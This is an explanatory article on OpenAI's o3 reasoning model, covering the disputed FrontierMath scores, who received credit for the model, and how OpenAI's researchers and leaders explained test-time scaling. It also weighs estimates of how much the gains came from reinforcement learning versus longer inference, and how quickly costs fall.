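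But the two scores may not measure the same thing. In a December clip included in the same-day video commentary *o3*, the presenters said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". The bar on their chart had a dark part and a taller light part. The commentator took the dark part to be the score for one attempt and the light part to be the consensus among many. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the benchmark's developers, instead described 25.2% at the time as a single-attempt score. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI's own lower figure matched the 10% Epoch AI found, which supports the commentator's reading. If that reading is right, OpenAI had shown a realistic score in December, but hardly anyone noticed it beside the 25%.

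Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It received that permission shortly before the o3 announcement. On the day of the livestream, McAleese had called FrontierMath and ARC "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated". OpenAI's access to the solutions weakens that guarantee, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on them.

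Neither score is comparable with current ones, because Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the new version.

### Who received credit for o3

OpenAI's April announcement ends with a list of contributors, ordered alphabetically by first name. Altman and Brockman appear without titles among the engineers and researchers. The list covers o3 and o4-mini together, so it does not show who worked on which model. It is also a poor guide to who worked on o3-preview, since OpenAI compiled it four months later for a different model.

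A comparison with the o1 page shows how much of the earlier group remained:

| Credit on o1 | On the April 2025 list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contributors | 15: Akkaya, Bansal, Brown, El-Kishky, Gordon, Kosaraju, Lightman, Parascandolo, Ren, Rohaninejad, Schwarzer, Song, Kevin Yu, Zhao, Zhou | 6: Chung, Cobbe, Kondraciuk, Selsam, Sutskever, Jason Wei |
| Leadership | 4: Chen, Kaiser, Pachocki, Tworek | 3: Fedus, Sidor, Zaremba |

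People missing from the o3 credits may still have worked on it. Fedus left OpenAI only a month before the release and may have contributed until then. Sidor still worked there that July. Jason Wei publicly promoted o3 in December as an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI has not explained how it chose whom to credit. It may have omitted people who had already left, but that would be a change in practice, because it credited Sutskever on o1 after he left.

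Other people have filled the gap with credits of their own. The commentator in *o3* called Brown one of the model's "co-creators" without giving a basis for it. The most detailed attributions come from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who announced 11 new hires to his staff at the end of June 2025 in a memo that Fortune (2025) printed in full. Six of the 11 are on OpenAI's April list:

| Researcher | Zuckerberg's description of their work on reasoning models |
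|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | "pioneered RL on chain of thought"; co-creator of the o-series |
| Shuchao Bi | Co-creator of o4-mini |
| Ji Lin | Helped build o3 and o4-mini |
| Hongyu Ren | Co-creator of o1-mini, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini |
| Jiahui Yu | Co-creator of o3 and o4-mini |
| Shengjia Zhao | Co-creator of o3 and "all mini models" |

Some evidence supports these descriptions. Bansal, Ren and Zhao were foundational contributors to o1, and Ren had presented o3-mini at the December event. Yu had led OpenAI's perception team, so a role in the released o3 is plausible, since one way it differed from o3-preview was that it could work with images.

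But Zuckerberg was introducing expensive recruits to his own staff, so he had good reason to describe their work generously. He did not define "co-creator" or say how it differed from having "helped build" a model, and he had no reason to mention the hundreds of contributors he had not hired. His memo names Ren, Yu and Zhao as co-creators of o3 but doesn't mention Tworek or Pachocki, who had both led the research on o1 and appear on the April list. The memo is reasonable evidence that these six people did significant work on the models, but not that they did more than the colleagues who stayed.

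## How did the researchers, Mark Chen and Sam Altman explain test-time scaling to the public?

OpenAI's researchers explained test-time scaling by saying that a model does better when it can think for longer about problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Sam Altman said that intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending, which is closer to an economic law. Mark Chen mostly presented results. By April 2025, OpenAI was also attributing its progress to more reinforcement learning (RL) and to models that could use tools while they reasoned.

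### What the researchers said

Noam Brown, Hunter Lightman and Ilge Akkaya gave the fullest early explanation soon after the release of o1-preview, on the podcast episode Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown defined reasoning by the problems that call for it, which are those where considering more options for longer improves the answer. He used a Sudoku as his example, because anyone can recognise a correct grid and could in theory keep trying until one worked. The capital of Bhutan is the opposite case. Someone who doesn't know it can think for two years without becoming any more accurate. (The host asked what the capital was, and Brown didn't know.)

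Brown called this difference a "generator verifier gap" and said problems lie on a spectrum between the two extremes. He used it to explain why o1 had improved most in science, mathematics and programming, where checking a solution is often much easier than producing one. Lightman expected longer thinking to keep improving o1 at tasks it already did well, but found it harder to predict the effect on tasks it did badly.

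Thinking for longer had worked before in games. Brown pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than the top human players if it had to move instantly. But it used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. That method did not work in poker, the subject of Brown's early research. He was impressed that o1's way of using extra time worked in many different fields.

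Lightman became convinced when a model trained with the new method beat the specialised mathematics systems his team had built. Its chains of thought also showed it noticing that it was stuck and going back. He had doubted that a model that predicts the next piece of text would ever do this. Brown said the team had long discussed how to produce such behaviour, then tried simply letting the model think for longer, and the behaviour appeared. Lightman said Brown suggested longer thinking at several points in the project and it helped each time.

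Akkaya put more emphasis on training, saying that RL had taught the o1 models to think and that this made them fundamentally different from earlier language models. Ahmed El-Kishky later gave TechCrunch a more technical definition of reasoning as spending compute efficiently to reach an answer. Brown's definition is about which problems benefit from extra compute, while El-Kishky's is about how well a model uses it, which depends on training.

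The researchers did not promise unlimited gains. Brown said o1-preview mattered because it offered a new dimension for scaling that was "so far pretty untapped", at a time when people worried about the cost of pretraining and the supply of data. But when the hosts asked about nearly infinite compute, he said that longer thinking clearly has diminishing returns. A computer could in theory try every possible proof until it found the right one. Lightman added that some unsolved problems might take a thousand years of thinking, and that nobody yet knew how the method scaled on them.

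### What Chen and Altman said

Chen explained less at the launches. In December 2024 he presented o3's benchmark scores, and at the April 2025 press conference, according to VentureBeat, he said that with o3 and o4-mini "we're going to see more advances". That September he and Jakub Pachocki discussed GPT-5 on a podcast from the investment firm a16z. The summary of *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists among its topics how OpenAI had combined fast replies with long reasoning, and why RL kept surprising sceptics.

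Altman was cautious when o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, calling o1 "still flawed, still limited". By the o3 announcement in December, he was talking about the "next phase" of AI. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, noted that the announcement came a month after widespread speculation that scaling was running into limits. Brown responded to that speculation more directly than Altman did, writing on X that there was "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue".

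Altman set out his general view in *Three Observations*, an essay that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 February 2025. His first observation was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(training compute, data and test-time compute)

Altman's formula is a rule of thumb, since he did not say how to measure intelligence or how to combine the three resources. As on OpenAI's September charts, each equal gain requires more spending than the last. Altman presented this as good news, because it meant a developer could spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains. Brown's account was narrower. He expected extra thinking to help with solving a Sudoku but not with naming the capital of Bhutan, while Altman's formula does not distinguish between kinds of task.

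Altman's other two observations explain why he thought the spending would be worthwhile. He wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases linearly. If the first and third observations are right, the value of AI eventually grows faster than the money spent on it. Altman supported the claim about cost with a price comparison, but he gave no data for the claim about value, which the case for ever-larger investment depends on.

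### The emphasis in April 2025

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it said large-scale reinforcement learning had shown the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pretraining of its GPT models. It said the trend had held through tenfold increases in both training compute and test-time reasoning during o3's development. OpenAI also said that o3 performed better than o1 in ChatGPT at the same cost and response time, and that its performance kept rising with more reasoning time.

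VentureBeat reported that Wenda Zhou and Ananya Kumar described the increase at the press conference as more than ten times the training compute of earlier versions. OpenAI made its own claim in a passage about RL, and Epoch AI read the related livestream chart as covering only RL compute. Whether the increase applied to all training or only to RL matters because RL was probably a small part of the total. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord gives an illustration in which RL brings total training compute to 1.01 times that of pretraining for o1 and 1.1 times for o3. In that case, a tenfold increase in RL compute would have raised total training compute by only about 9%.

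OpenAI had also used RL to teach the models both how and when to use tools. Greg Brockman said that o3 had made about 600 tool calls in a row on one hard task. With tools, o3 could use extra test-time compute to look up new information or run a calculation, as well as to reason for longer. o1 could not browse the web at launch, so if it lacked a fact such as the capital of Bhutan, longer thinking would not have supplied it.

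### Search or reinforcement learning?

On the day OpenAI announced o3 in December, François Chollet guessed that the model ran a guided search while answering, but OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed its gains to scaling up RL beyond o1.

Chollet based his guess on his view that earlier models could only retrieve and apply what they had memorised, which he compares to a store of small programs. In the analysis ARC Prize published, he inferred from o3's success on unfamiliar puzzles that it could build new programs, in the form of chains of thought, by searching through many candidates while another model judged them. Such a search would also explain how a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens.

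OpenAI's earlier work made the idea plausible. Metz (2024) recalled in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that in May 2023 the company had described training a model by rewarding each correct step in a mathematical solution. A scorer that rates individual steps could also guide a search.

McAleese's explanation does not involve such a search. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* describes RL in mathematics and programming as having a clear goal, much as AlphaGo's training had the goal of winning. Earlier chatbots relied mostly on RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

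Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued that the cost of o3-preview was weak evidence that it used search, because 1,024 ordinary chains of thought per puzzle could explain that cost. He thought the simplest explanation was that it used o1's method on a larger scale, probably with a larger underlying model. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called combining search with RL a "dead end", according to *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

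McAleese is the better source on how OpenAI built o3, since he worked there and Chollet said he was speculating. But McAleese's statement was about the model's training and doesn't establish whether the December test used a separate scorer to choose among the attempts. ARC Prize's April results for the released o3 didn't settle this either. The model scored far above the roughly 30% at which ordinary single-chain systems clustered on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize suggested that better sampling might be the reason but called this speculative.

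Chollet took o3 as proof that "architecture is everything" and that further progress would need new ideas. But if McAleese and Lambert were right, OpenAI could make much more progress by continuing with the same approach.

### Two meanings of "thinking longer"

The public explanations of "thinking longer" often didn't distinguish between longer chains of thought and more attempts. In Brown's Sudoku example, the solver makes many attempts, trying one grid after another and checking each. In Lightman's description, the model extends a single chain when it notices a mistake and goes back. On launch day Metz told readers that o1 considers "a number of related prompts" and summarises the best response, which sounds more like choosing among attempts. Lambert complained in Interconnects that many of OpenAI's charts were misleading about how the extra compute was used.

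In OpenAI's defence, the boundary is not sharp, because a model that drops one approach and tries another has in effect made a second attempt within the same chain. Lambert himself says the best results from any test-time method require more than one output. But readers of a benchmark score still need to know which method produced it.

OpenAI was clearer about this in April. It reported single-attempt scores for o3 and o4-mini on the 2025 AIME separately from scores for consensus among eight attempts, which were 100% for both models. The single-attempt scores were already above 98%, so the results show little about how much extra attempts help on harder problems. The complaint applies more strongly to the December announcement, where OpenAI did not make the method clear.

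### How much of the gain came from training?

The effects of training and test-time compute are hard to separate because RL teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well. In October 2025, Ord tried to estimate how much each contributed in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He needed a reasoning model and the model it was trained from, so he used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed it was trained from the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5.

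He plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the length of its output and extended the line back to the older model's output length. The gap between the two models at that length is the gain from reinforcement learning with test-time compute held fixed, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer output.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
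|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had estimated that the split between training and test-time compute was about even, counting the reasoning model's score with thinking switched off as the effect of training. Ord replied that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their estimate for training included some test-time compute.

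RL mattered more than the table might suggest. On MATH level 5, the reasoning model could productively write up to 30 times as much, and Ord agrees that RL made this possible. His percentages are more useful for showing how much of the gain adds to the cost of every answer.

Ord relied on OpenAI's charts for the company's models. On the AIME, 100 times more test-time compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The o3 livestream chart shows a similar rate for RL, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increased ten-thousandfold.

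Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on those slopes. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, which also had few data points. RL methods also differ in efficiency, and in one smaller-scale comparison a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. RL was still a small part of OpenAI's training costs, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI also notes that RL lets models do some tasks they could not have done before with any amount of test-time compute, but it agrees with Ord that where both approaches work, adding test-time compute often seems more efficient.

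None of this separates the effects of RL training and thinking time on the improvement from o1 to o3, because OpenAI increased compute for both at once. The closest evidence is OpenAI's statement that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and response time, which suggests that longer thinking doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the underlying model may also have improved, so the comparison cannot show how much RL contributed.

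### The cost of logarithmic gains

Performance improves only logarithmically with compute, so the best answers are expensive to produce. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this would make access to AI less equal, pointing to a new OpenAI subscription tier that cost ten times as much. He thought the time when everyone could use the same AI, as everyone can buy the same Coke, was over.

The usual reply is that prices fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Its February article had put the fall very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. In one example from that article, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December.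 GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 benchmark but only 3.23-fold on the 2024 AIME. The rate makes a large difference to how long a high price lasts. If a score costs 100 times too much today, the wait until it becomes affordable is log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall):

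| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years until 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | Erol, AIME 2024 | 3.9 |
| 5-fold | Epoch AI, February 2026, lower figure | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | Altman; Epoch AI, February 2026, upper figure | 2.0 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.8 |
| 24.5-fold | Erol, MATH 500 | 1.4 |

So falling prices are good evidence against the claim that a particular ability will stay expensive. They are less reassuring to anyone who wants the best results available now, since developers can spend the savings on even longer chains of thought. Epoch AI also cautioned that the decline in prices might slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than their general reliability would suggest.

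*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a high price may also be worth paying, because a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Logarithmic gains on a benchmark would then be a poor measure of value, since the last few points might be the ones that matter. The post does not settle whether such thresholds exist. Altman assumes something similar when he claims that value grows faster than exponentially.
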